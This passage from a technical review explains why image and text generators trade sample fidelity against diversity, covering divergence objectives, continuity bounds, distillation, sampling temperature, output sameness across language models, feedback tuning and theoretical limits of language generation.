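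"Data" here means the number of images processed, including repeats. The training mix held 100 million images. The largest model went through it between 3.9 and 7.7 times, while the smallest was trained on less than a quarter of it. The study therefore measures the effect of longer training as much as that of larger datasets. It also doesn't report recall or any other separate measure of diversity.

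One result is that the best guidance scale fell as models grew and as they trained for longer. A model that needs less guidance loses less diversity in reaching its best score.

### Better models on the same data

ImageNet allows the opposite comparison, because its size has stayed the same while generators have improved. The following values of improved precision and recall come from *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) and *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026).

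| Generator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting, latent L/2 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Priming-L, 80 passes over the data | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Priming-L, 160 passes over the data | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| WF-XL/2 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Some of these differences are trade-offs between precision and recall. BigGAN-deep's high precision and low recall are typical of truncation, and WF-XL/2 has both the highest recall and the lowest precision. But StyleGAN-XL and Priming-L have the same precision, and Priming-L's recall is 0.10 to 0.12 higher, so it gains diversity without losing fidelity or using more photographs. Doubling Priming-L's training time also raised recall slightly at the same precision, but this increase means little because the two papers' values differ by about 0.02 for what appear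 to be the same Drifting models.

The dataset therefore did not limit the older generators. ImageNet's 1.28 million images contained enough information to train a better model, and they probably contain enough to improve on current models too.

### What "more data does not remove it" can mean

No study has yet trained an image generator on so much data that its samples matched real photographs on every measure, and Tang's GANs fell short even with unlimited training data. The amount of data still matters, however. In Farnia and colleagues' subsets, halving the training set reduced StyleGAN-XL's Vendi score by about a third, and the variance of diffusion models keeps falling as the training set grows.

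These experiments also do not show that the trade-off is permanent. A model whose distribution Q equals the data distribution P has no trade-off, whatever its training set. Most of the studies measured the distance to real data at one setting, and none plotted a full fidelity–diversity front for each dataset size. The distance could shrink while the slope of the front stayed the same or became steeper.

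The trade-off may shrink only slowly even if data and models grow together. Doubling a dataset doubles the examples of every kind of image, so a kind that was ten times rarer than another remains ten times rarer. Suppose 90% of images are of common kinds, which a model gets wrong 1% of the time, and 10% are of rare kinds, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. Leaving out the rare kinds raises fidelity, the share of images the model gets right, from 98.1% to 99%. If error rates are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, four times as much data halves both rates. Leaving out the rare kinds then raises fidelity from 99.05% to 99.5%, which is half the earlier gain.

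That calculation assumes that errors fall towards zero, which requires a network that can represent P and a training method that can find it. It also assumes that the extra images come from the distribution the model should learn, which is false if the developer has filtered them by appearance.

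## What besides lack of data keeps a model from matching its data?

Even with unlimited data, a model can miss the data distribution P, because its network can produce only some distributions and P may not be one of them. Training then moves towards the closest distribution the network can produce, as measured by the training objective. Many generators are also limited because they turn noise into images with a continuous function, which cannot pass from one kind of image to another without producing something in between. Generators that work in one or a few steps can have both problems.

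### One bell curve for two clusters

Suppose half of the data come from N(−3, 1), a Gaussian with mean −3 and variance 1, and half from N(3, 1). A model that can produce only a single Gaussian cannot match the data.

Training by likelihood minimises KL(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q) over real data. A single Gaussian minimises it by matching the mean and variance of the data. Here the data have mean 0 and variance 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each cluster and 9 from the distance between the cluster centres and 0. The best single Gaussian by this measure is therefore N(0, 10). About 25% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with about 2% of the data.

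The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages log(Q/P) over the model's own samples. Minimising it places a Gaussian almost exactly over one cluster, so the model misses half of the data.

| Model | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), wide | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), one cluster | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The narrow model has a high KL(P‖Q) because half of the real data are extremely improbable under it. The missing cluster hardly affects KL(Q‖P), since the model never produces a sample there. KL(Q‖P) is only about log 2, or 0.69, because the model makes the right-hand cluster twice as common as it should be.

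Vérine (2024), in *Quality and Diversity in Generative Models through the lens of f-divergences*, fits one Gaussian to two clusters in the same way and also considers the total variation distance. In that example, the distance is lower when the Gaussian covers a single cluster, but a slight change in the gap between the clusters can make it lower for a wide Gaussian that covers both. With centres at −3 and 3, the total variation distance is 0.41 for the wide Gaussian and 0.50 for the single-cluster one.

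Models trained by likelihood should therefore tend to cover all the data and also produce some samples where there is no data. GANs are harder to predict because their ideal objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, lies between the two KL divergences.

If the model could also produce mixtures of two Gaussians, all these objectives would have the same minimum, Q = P. The choice of objective matters only when the model class (the set of distributions the network can produce) doesn't include P, or when training stops short of the minimum. In practice, at least one of these is always true.

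The value of the objective also doesn't determine how errors are distributed across the data. In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) fitted rescaled Gaussians to data from two equally common groups, keeping each group's share of the samples correct. Several models had the same overall Jensen–Shannon divergence of 1, but one had nearly equal divergences for the two groups, while others had 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. Uneven errors of this kind produced the trade-off in the earlier example of easy and hard images.

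### Precision and recall as objectives

All the objectives above are f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio P/Q:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q × f(P/Q)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives KL(P‖Q), and f(u) = −log u gives KL(Q‖P).

Every point on the precision–recall curve corresponds to an f-divergence too. Sajjadi and colleagues had linked the point λ = 1 to the total variation distance. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows*, extended it to every λ. They define a divergence D_λ with f(u) = max(λu, 1) − max(λ, 1) and prove that

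α(λ) = min(1, λ) − D_λ(P‖Q)

Minimising D_λ is therefore the same as maximising precision at that point of the curve. They also prove that D_λ is, up to rescaling, the only f-divergence with a decreasing linear relationship to α(λ).

The two Gaussian models show what the choice of λ does:

| λ | Precision / recall, N(0, 10) | Precision / recall, N(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 / 0.91 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
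| 1 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.50 |

The curves cross, so neither model is better overall. The wide model is better for λ = 0.5 and the narrow one for λ = 2.

Conversely, Verine and colleagues prove that any f-divergence with a smooth enough f is a weighted sum of the D_λ over all λ, so each ordinary objective implicitly weights precision against recall. The weights on the D_λ are below, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in its usual scaling. Verine's thesis omits the factor of ½, which does not change where the minimum is. D_λ is at most the smaller of λ and 1, and adding up these maximum values with their weights gives the most that each half of the curve can contribute.

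| Objective | Weight on D_λ | Largest contribution from λ < 1 (recall) | Largest contribution from λ > 1 (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 1/λ² | unlimited | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2λ(λ + 1)) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 1/λ | 1 | unlimited |

Vérine concludes from the weights that even KL(Q‖P) favours recall, since 1/λ is largest when λ is small. The ceilings suggest that this conclusion is too strong, because D_λ is tiny when λ is small. Experiments partly support it, though. Verine and colleagues trained normalising flows, invertible networks with exactly computable probabilities, on handwritten digits. The flows trained for a λ above 0.1 had higher precision than one trained with KL(Q‖P).

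In the same experiments, raising λ made the digits look better, but the flow then produced mostly 0, 1, 6, 7 and 9. On a dataset of clothing, it produced mostly trousers.

Training a GAN directly on D_λ fails because the discriminator's gradients vanish. Verine and colleagues therefore train the discriminator on a better-behaved divergence, use its output to estimate P/Q for each sample, and compute D_λ from these estimates to update the generator. They trained BigGAN on CIFAR-10 in this way:

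| Objective | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN loss | 86.5% | 65.7% | 13.4 |
| D_λ, λ = 0.1 | 81.8% | 74.6% | 11.6 |
| D_λ, λ = 1 | 83.0% | 69.4% | 14.0 |
| D_λ, λ = 5 | 83.4% | 56.9% | 32.5 |
| D_λ, λ = 20 | 90.0% | 21.8% | 67.0 |

The objective moves the model along the trade-off, but raising λ from 0.1 to 5 lowers recall by 18 points and raises precision by less than 2. The results were better on faces, where fine-tuning an existing BigGAN with λ = 2 raised precision from 65.6% to 81.1% and lowered recall from 10.2% to 8.7%. Truncating the original model to about the same precision lowered its recall to 4.8%.

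### Crossing the gap between modes

The generator of a GAN and the decoder of a VAE are continuous functions, so a small change in the noise makes a small change in the image. The Lipschitz constant of such a function is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs. For a single noise variable, the constant is the function's steepest slope.

Suppose a generator takes noise from N(0, 1) and its slope is at most 10. The data form two equally common clusters, separated by an empty gap of width 4. To cover both clusters, the generator must cross the gap, which takes an interval of noise at least 4/10 = 0.4 long. If the clusters receive equal shares of the samples, the shortest such interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2, where the noise is densest, and about 16% of all samples land in the gap.

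The alternative is to stay in one cluster. The generator then wastes nothing and loses half of the data.

The trade-off is worse for rare clusters. If one cluster holds 95% of the data and another holds 5%, a generator that gives the rare cluster its full 5% must cross the gap between them at latent values from 1.245 to 1.645. About 5.7% of samples fall in that range, so the generator produces more defective samples than samples of the rare cluster.

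The training objective now decides between the two faults. For two equal clusters, and assuming that the samples inside each cluster have the right distribution, the scores are:

| Generator | KL(P‖Q) | Jensen–Shannon | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both clusters, 16% of samples in the gap | 0.17 | 0.06 | infinite |
| Produces one cluster only | infinite | 0.22 | 0.69 |

A VAE should cover both clusters, and so should a GAN that minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Real GANs often drop modes, so unstable training and the limits of finite discriminators must be part of the reason.

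### The general bounds

More noise variables don't remove the problem. Among all regions that hold a given share of Gaussian noise, a half-space has the smallest boundary in any number of dimensions, so the one-dimensional split is already the cheapest. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, use this fact to limit precision. They assume Gaussian noise, a generator with Lipschitz constant at most L, and data in two equally common parts a distance D apart. If the generator samples both parts equally, its precision a must satisfy

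a + (D / (√(2π) L)) × exp(−z²/2) ≤ 1

where z is the point below which a share a/2 of N(0, 1) lies. With D = 4 and L = 10, precision can be at most 84.4%, almost the same as the 84.1% from the direct calculation.

Tanielian and colleagues also prove an upper bound on precision for many equally common parts, also assuming that the noise space divides into equal cells, one per part. With the same D and L and full recall, precision can be at most about 73% for 100 parts, 58% for 1,000 and 40% for a million. They expect this bound to be loose, so real precision should be lower.

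To see where the wasted samples fall, they ranked generated images by how fast the generator's output changes around each one's noise input. The images where it changes fastest included digits halfway between 0 and 6 and shoes with impossible shapes. When the data were nine clusters of points in the plane, discarding the 30% of samples with the fastest change left samples with almost perfect precision. On handwritten digits, discarding the top 20% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% and lowered recall from 93.7% to 91.8%.

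Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, asked how steep a generator must be. To produce an equal mixture of two Gaussians exactly, with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

σ × exp(d²/(8σ²))

The slope needed is 90 for the clusters at −3 and 3, and about 5 × 10²¹ for clusters at −10 and 10, which Salmona and colleagues used in an experiment. If the clusters are completely separate, no finite slope is enough.

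They also derived lower bounds on the total variation distance between P and Q. These bounds hold however the generator divides its samples, but they are not tight. In the example with a gap of 4 and a slope of 10, the bound is 0.08, about half the smallest distance a generator can reach.

The experiment used 50,000 samples from the mixture with centres at −10 and 10. The VAE produced both clusters but also many samples between them. The GAN, whose slope grew much larger, put few samples between the clusters but missed parts of them. A diffusion model avoided both faults.

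Engineers often limit a GAN generator's slope to keep training stable, as in BigGAN. When Salmona and colleagues limited every layer so that the whole generator had a slope of at most 1, the GAN produced samples in only one of the data's two clusters. Raising the limit to 5, 15 and 25 let it produce both clusters but made training more prone to collapse.

How much this matters for photographs depends on whether they form separate clusters, which Salmona and colleagues call an open question. They suggest that GANs do well on faces because faces vary smoothly from one to another. Class labels help because the generator then needs to cover only one class at a time, but Tanielian and colleagues argue that gaps remain within complicated classes, such as pictures of bubbles in many settings.

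### Why many steps help

A diffusion model applies its network many times, and the slopes of successive steps multiply. Fifty steps with a slope of 1.2 each can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000, even though the network itself is smooth.

The same arithmetic applies when the sampler takes fewer steps. In flow matching, the network gives each point a velocity, which the sampler follows to move the point from noise to image. Suppose the velocity can differ by at most 5 between points one unit apart, and the process takes one unit of time. With N equal steps, the whole map has a slope of at most (1 + 5/N)^N. The last column applies this bound to the gap of width 4, with both clusters sampled equally.

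| Steps | Greatest slope of the whole map | Least share of samples in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 26% |
| 4 | 26 | 6% |
| 50 | 117 | 1.4% |
| unlimited | 148 | 1.1% |

The escape is therefore only partial, because a smooth velocity leaves some waste even with infinitely many steps. Diffusion models also have trouble with proportions. In Salmona and colleagues' tests on pictures of the digits 3 and 7, the diffusion model kept the two digits apart but produced them in the wrong ratio. This is probably because the correct denoising direction inside a well-separated cluster hardly depends on how common the cluster is, so the network can learn the ratio only from noise levels at which the clusters overlap.

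### Generators with few steps

Sampling in dozens or hundreds of steps is slow, but *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (Regmi and Li, 2026) explains why just taking fewer steps fails. During training, a straight line connects each noise sample to its image, but the network has to learn one smooth velocity for all the lines that pass near a point. The resulting paths curve, so a large step leaves them. Developers therefore distil a many-step "teacher" into a few-step "student".

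The student can learn steeper functions than the teacher's single steps, so the values in the table above do not limit it. But a one-step student is again a single continuous map from noise to images, so the bounds of Tanielian and colleagues and of Salmona and colleagues apply to it. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) states that a diffusion model's capacity falls significantly when it runs in few steps.

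In distribution matching distillation, a popular method, the training objective is a further obstacle. It minimises the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. As *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) explains, this penalises samples that are unlikely under the teacher but not teacher modes that the student never produces. The student can therefore miss modes, like the single Gaussian that settled on one cluster. A later version adds a discriminator trained on real data to counter this loss, but according to *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), the discriminator also brings the instability of GAN training, and the mode collapse is considerably worse in video.

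Developers usually distil from a guided teacher, which can narrow the student further because the student copies a distribution that has already lost variety. *1.x-Distill* (2026) reports that switching off the teacher's guidance early in denoising, while keeping the rest of the method, significantly improved diversity without lowering fidelity. In that case, part of the lost diversity came from the guided target rather than from the student.

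Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, compared five distilled students (SD3.5-Large-Turbo, Sana-Sprint, Qwen-Image-Lightning, LCM-SDXL and Z-Image-Turbo) with their teachers. They generated 256 images per prompt and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k images passes an automatic check against the prompt. Pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over prompts, where q is the probability that a single image passes the check for a given prompt.

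Suppose a teacher succeeds half the time on each of two prompts, while its student always succeeds on one and succeeds only 10% of the time on the other. With one image per prompt, the student has the higher average success rate, 0.55 to 0.50. With eight images per prompt, the average chance of at least one success is 0.996 for the teacher and 0.78 for the student, because extra attempts help the student only on the second prompt, where it rarely succeeds.

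Wang and colleagues used four benchmarks, and for those with graded scores they took the expected best score among k images. Every student led its teacher at k = 1, but the teacher overtook it at some larger k in 16 of the 20 comparisons. LCM-SDXL was the only student to stay ahead, and it did so on all four benchmarks.

A model that repeated one correct image would score 1 on pass@k at every k, so pass@k does not measure diversity directly. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared SD3.5-Large with its Turbo student on three prompts that both models always satisfied, generating 100 images per prompt with each. The average distance between two images, in CLIP features, was 2.5 to 3.4 times as large for the teacher as for the student. This agrees with the earlier finding that XL-Turbo's images are much less varied than Stable Diffusion XL's, but three prompts is a very small sample.

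LCM-SDXL is a useful exception because it also generates in few steps. It was trained with consistency distillation, which requires the student to predict the same final image from different points along one of the teacher's paths. The starting noise therefore still determines the image, and the student has less freedom to send many starting points to the same kind of picture. Wang and colleagues trained students from a shared FLUX teacher with different objectives. With distribution matching, images for the same prompt became more alike as training went on, and the best of 64 images scored worse. With MeanFlow, a method related to consistency distillation, the images stayed diverse and the best of 64 scored better.

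So in these tests the objective mattered more than the small number of steps. The continuity limit could still do harm that the tests would not reveal, because the images that fit one prompt may not form well-separated clusters.

### What larger models and longer training can fix

Larger networks can represent more distributions, so the choice of objective should matter less as models grow. Distillation partly reverses this because the student must do the same work in far fewer steps.

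Continuity is a harder limit to overcome. For a gap of fixed width, the share of samples that land in the gap is roughly inversely proportional to the generator's slope, so raising the slope from 10 to 100 cuts that share from 16% to 1.6%. Salmona and colleagues found that the slope of a VAE's decoder grew in proportion to its number of layers but only logarithmically with training time. Doubling the depth might therefore halve the share of samples in the gap, while longer training would help less and less. Deeper GANs, however, became unstable. Neither adding layers nor training longer raises the slope fast enough for well-separated clusters, since moving the two Gaussians from ±3 to ±4 raises the necessary slope from 90 to almost 3,000. Adding sampling steps or conditioning on a class or prompt is easier.

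Scale doesn't help when the target itself is too narrow, as with a strongly guided teacher or a heavily filtered training set.

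## Do text generators show the same trade-off?

Most text generators show the same trade-off. One setting can make a language model's text more reliable but less varied, much as guidance does for images, and tuning on human preferences seems to have a similar effect. One cause from the previous section is absent because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed list, so it can switch between kinds of text without producing something halfway between them.

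### Temperature and nucleus sampling

At each step, the network gives every possible token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by the temperature, T, before this conversion raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model is continuing "The dog" and can choose only "barked", "slept" or "evaporated", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature T = 0.5, each probability is raised to the power 1/T = 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

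| Temperature | barked | slept | evaporated | Effective number of words | Chance of 20 choices without "evaporated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 2.8 | 1% |

The effective number of words is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score. The last column assumes 20 such choices in a row. One absurd word can spoil a passage, so a small change at each step has a large effect on whole texts.

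Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, it keeps "barked" and "slept" and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. It may keep one token where the next word is nearly certain, and hundreds where many words are plausible. Because it removes "evaporated" entirely, the model can't generate any text with that word at that point, whereas cooling only makes such texts rare.

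### Text GANs and whole temperature curves

In ordinary training, a language model predicts the next word of text that people wrote, but when it is generating, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Many researchers blamed this mismatch for incoherent output, and from about 2017 several teams trained GANs to write text instead, because a GAN's generator learns from its own output.

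Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that much of the reported progress was not real. The early papers measured only quality, often on artificial text from a small network with fixed random weights, where the exact probability of each sequence can be computed. On that test (lower is better), four GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, while a model trained by maximum likelihood scored 9.40. Lowering the likelihood-trained model's sampling temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. At a temperature close to zero it scored 4.58, the best of all, by producing the same sequence over and over.

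Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, to distinguish better models from those that were effectively sampling at a lower temperature. On news sentences, the likelihood-trained model beat every GAN across the range, on both a measure of shared word sequences and scores from separate language models. It did so even though the researchers ran 300 trials to find good training settings for their own GAN and only a sixth as many for the likelihood-trained model. The GAN's diversity also dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so some of its apparent gain in quality probably came from training that implicitly lowered the temperature.

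The gap later narrowed. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), a GAN did slightly better than the likelihood-trained model on one distance measure across temperatures, but the likelihood-trained model's text was more varied by another measure. GANs were never as successful with text as with images.

The word-overlap measure was a poor guide to quality. When the likelihood-trained model scored the same as real news, its sentences were often incoherent. It wrote consistently good sentences only at a temperature where its overlap score for five-word sequences was twice that of real news.

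Temperature is also a flawed control because real systems apply it to each choice separately, not to complete texts. Suppose a text begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B, so the text beginning with B is the most likely complete text, at 40%. Cooling the distribution over complete texts to T = 0.5 would raise that text's share to 82%. Cooling each choice separately instead raises the share of texts beginning with A to 69%. Guidance has a similar defect. Caccia and colleagues tried two methods with less of this bias, one of which discards texts to which the model assigns low probability. The methods gave slightly better trade-offs, but one was very slow and the other allowed only coarse adjustments.

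### Precision and recall for text

In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) adapted the nearest-neighbour versions of precision and recall from images to text. They ran 4,000 human texts and 4,000 generated ones through GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to get features. They then dropped the directions in which the features hardly vary and computed the two scores as for images, with k = 4.

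To check the method, they used news articles on world affairs and sport as the reference. One test set contained only world news, and another added business and technology articles. MAUVE, a popular single score for text, was almost the same for both sets, but precision and recall distinguished the set with missing topics from the set with extra ones.

They also compared models directly, using one model's creative writing as the reference for another's. Measured against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Almost everything Mistral wrote resembled something Llama wrote, but Mistral missed part of Llama's range.

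*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the temperature can raise precision, as expected, but raising it often lowers recall. The three-word example suggests why. At T = 2, a 20-word text almost always contains an absurdity, so hardly any samples resemble texts that people write. The output is more varied, but the extra variety doesn't match the variety in the data distribution.

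As with images, recall hardly responds to wrong proportions. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, proposed two measures that take proportions into account. Each set of texts becomes a set of weighted points in feature space, which can be clusters or single texts. Then

fidelity = exp(−A/κ)  and  diversity = exp(−(W − A)/κ)

A is the average distance from a generated point to its nearest reference point. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the generated points would have to move to reproduce the reference set in the right proportions. κ is the average distance between two random reference points, which puts the scores on a common scale. The two scores multiply to exp(−W/κ), so they split W into two parts.

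Suppose the reference texts cover two equally common topics, at 0 and 10 on a line, so that κ is 5.

| Generated texts | A | W | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Half at 1, half at 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 80% at 0, 20% at 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 |

The last row would have perfect recall.

Wang and colleagues tested the measures on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with known topics. The reference set covered ten topics, and the test sets covered one to ten of them. In all ten collections they built, diversity rose with the number of topics in the test set, while fidelity mostly showed no trend. Replacing the reference topics one at a time with outside ones lowered fidelity by about 0.01 per topic.

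A second experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote a small set of seed problems many times, with the number of seeds ranging from 0.1% to 10% of the original training problems. Wang and colleagues then trained a small model on each of the seven resulting datasets. Its accuracy on real test problems had a correlation of 0.97 with the diversity score and −0.67 with fidelity, though the latter was not statistically significant. But the datasets were built to differ mainly in their number of seeds, so any score that rises with that number would have correlated with accuracy about as well.

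### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known recent evidence of narrow output. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models. They report 25 of the models in detail. They measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine between their feature vectors, which is 1 for identical answers and was between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

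At T = 1 and p = 0.9, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to a request came, on average, from about eight models. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

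Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected mainly to this evidence's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. Those answers share no topic or format, so any sensible answers to the same request look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead took pairs of answers to one request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

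Some of the effect remains, since *Artificial Hivemind* reported that 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because *Artificial Hivemind* seems to average the similarities for each request before counting, while the re-examination counted individual pairs.

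Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the metaphors do not form two groups. In their own sample, from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used the river and 13.6% the weaver, though some answers offered several metaphors. In the original data from 43 models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. One metaphor dominates and is followed by a long tail of rare ones, so the answers are if anything more concentrated than originally described. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The newer models' answers were no more varied than the older models', with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

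Changing the prompt helped somewhat. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread over more directions in feature space, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

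Neither study compared the models with people, so the results show that models' answers are alike but not how much human variety is missing from them. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time. If most people asked for a metaphor for time would also write about a river, a model that does so 80% of the time could be matching its data distribution well.

### What feedback tuning does to the distribution

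Jiang and colleagues did not test what causes the sameness, but they list shared training data and tuning among the possible causes. Developers tune a model after its main round of training on a large body of text, first on example answers and then on human feedback. In the feedback stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model further to raise the predicted reward.

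The mathematics of this last step gives a reason to expect less variety. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model P₀. The distribution that best balances reward r against the penalty is proportional to

P₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

This has the same form as the tilted density that strong guidance would ideally produce. If two kinds of answer are equally common before tuning and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, then with β = 0.1 the better-rewarded kind makes up 88% of the output after tuning. This shift away from the distribution of human text is intended, so the tuned model's lack of variety needn't mean that it failed to learn that distribution.

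The effect is worse if the reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed with the average rating much less among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is a statistical artefact, because restricting the range of a variable shrinks its correlation with others. But small errors of this kind would be enough to make a reward model favour one good answer over another.

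Le Bronnec and colleagues compared tuned models with their untuned versions. When the models continued web articles from the first ten words, the tuned ones had higher precision and lower recall. Tuned models also had lower recall when writing Wikipedia-style biographies, but they regained much of it when the prompt contained several example biographies. Newer image models likewise regained much of their recall when given detailed captions.

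The Llama 2 models all ran at the same settings (T = 0.6 and p = 0.9), so sampling controls do not explain the difference within that family. But the tuned models received an extra instruction to continue the text, and some were tuned only on example answers, with no human feedback. Because each model ran at a single temperature, the comparison also can't show whether tuning improves the trade-off or only acts like a lower temperature. Caccia and colleagues used curves to answer that question for GANs. On the effect of feedback alone, Schaeffer and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues (2024) found less diversity after feedback tuning than after tuning on example answers.

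### Generation in the limit

Separately, theorists have studied whether a generator that sees unlimited examples can, in principle, produce output that is both valid and varied. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described the problem as a game in which a language is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all true statements or all programs that run.

1. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long.
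2. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, leaving none out forever.
3. After each string, the generator outputs a string that has not yet appeared.

The generator wins if everything it outputs belongs to K after some finite number of rounds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm wins for every list of candidates. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most interesting lists, no algorithm can work out which language K is.

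An example in which the strings are whole numbers shows how both can be true. The candidates are the numbers from 0 up, the numbers from −1 up, the numbers from −2 up, and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers. A generator that always outputs a positive number larger than any before it is valid in every candidate, so it does not have to identify K. But it never outputs a negative number, even when K contains some.

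Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator can have both consistency, meaning it never produces invalid strings, and breadth, meaning it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen. In the terms used for images, consistency is a precision of 1 and breadth is a recall of 1, both defined in terms of supports.

For the whole numbers, the answer is no. The adversary first reveals numbers from 0 up. If the generator can succeed on that language, its possible outputs must at some point be exactly the unseen numbers from 0 up. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the possible outputs are exactly the unseen numbers from −1 up, then reveals −2, and so on. The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, so K is the set of all whole numbers. But the generator's possible outputs left out unseen members of K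 infinitely many times, so no number of examples is enough to guarantee that they include every unseen member from then on.

The general theorem concerns examples drawn at random from a distribution whose support is K. It has two conditions:

- The list of candidates is not identifiable, meaning that no algorithm could eventually name K from valid examples alone.
- A computer can always decide whether the generator is able to produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this holds for any generator that writes token by token with a finite computation for each token, which includes today's language models.

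Under these conditions, no generator achieves both consistency and breadth, however many examples it gets. The proof shows that such a generator would solve Gold's problem. One could test which strings it can produce, compare the results with the candidates, and so identify K, which is impossible by assumption. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially in the number of examples. Later work by Charikar and Pabbaraju and by Kalavasis and colleagues extended the impossibility to generators of any kind, for collections that fail a variant of Angluin's condition.

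### Negative examples and occasional mistakes

The impossibility no longer holds if the generator also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. It can then use the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate listed before K eventually conflicts with a label, so after finitely many changes the generator settles on K and can produce all of it. In the example, labelling −3 invalid rules out the set of all whole numbers, which valid examples alone could never do.

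Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for tuning on human feedback, but in the measurements above such tuning reduced diversity. The theorem and the measurements are compatible because the theorem assumes labels that separate valid strings from invalid ones, while much human feedback ranks one valid answer above another.

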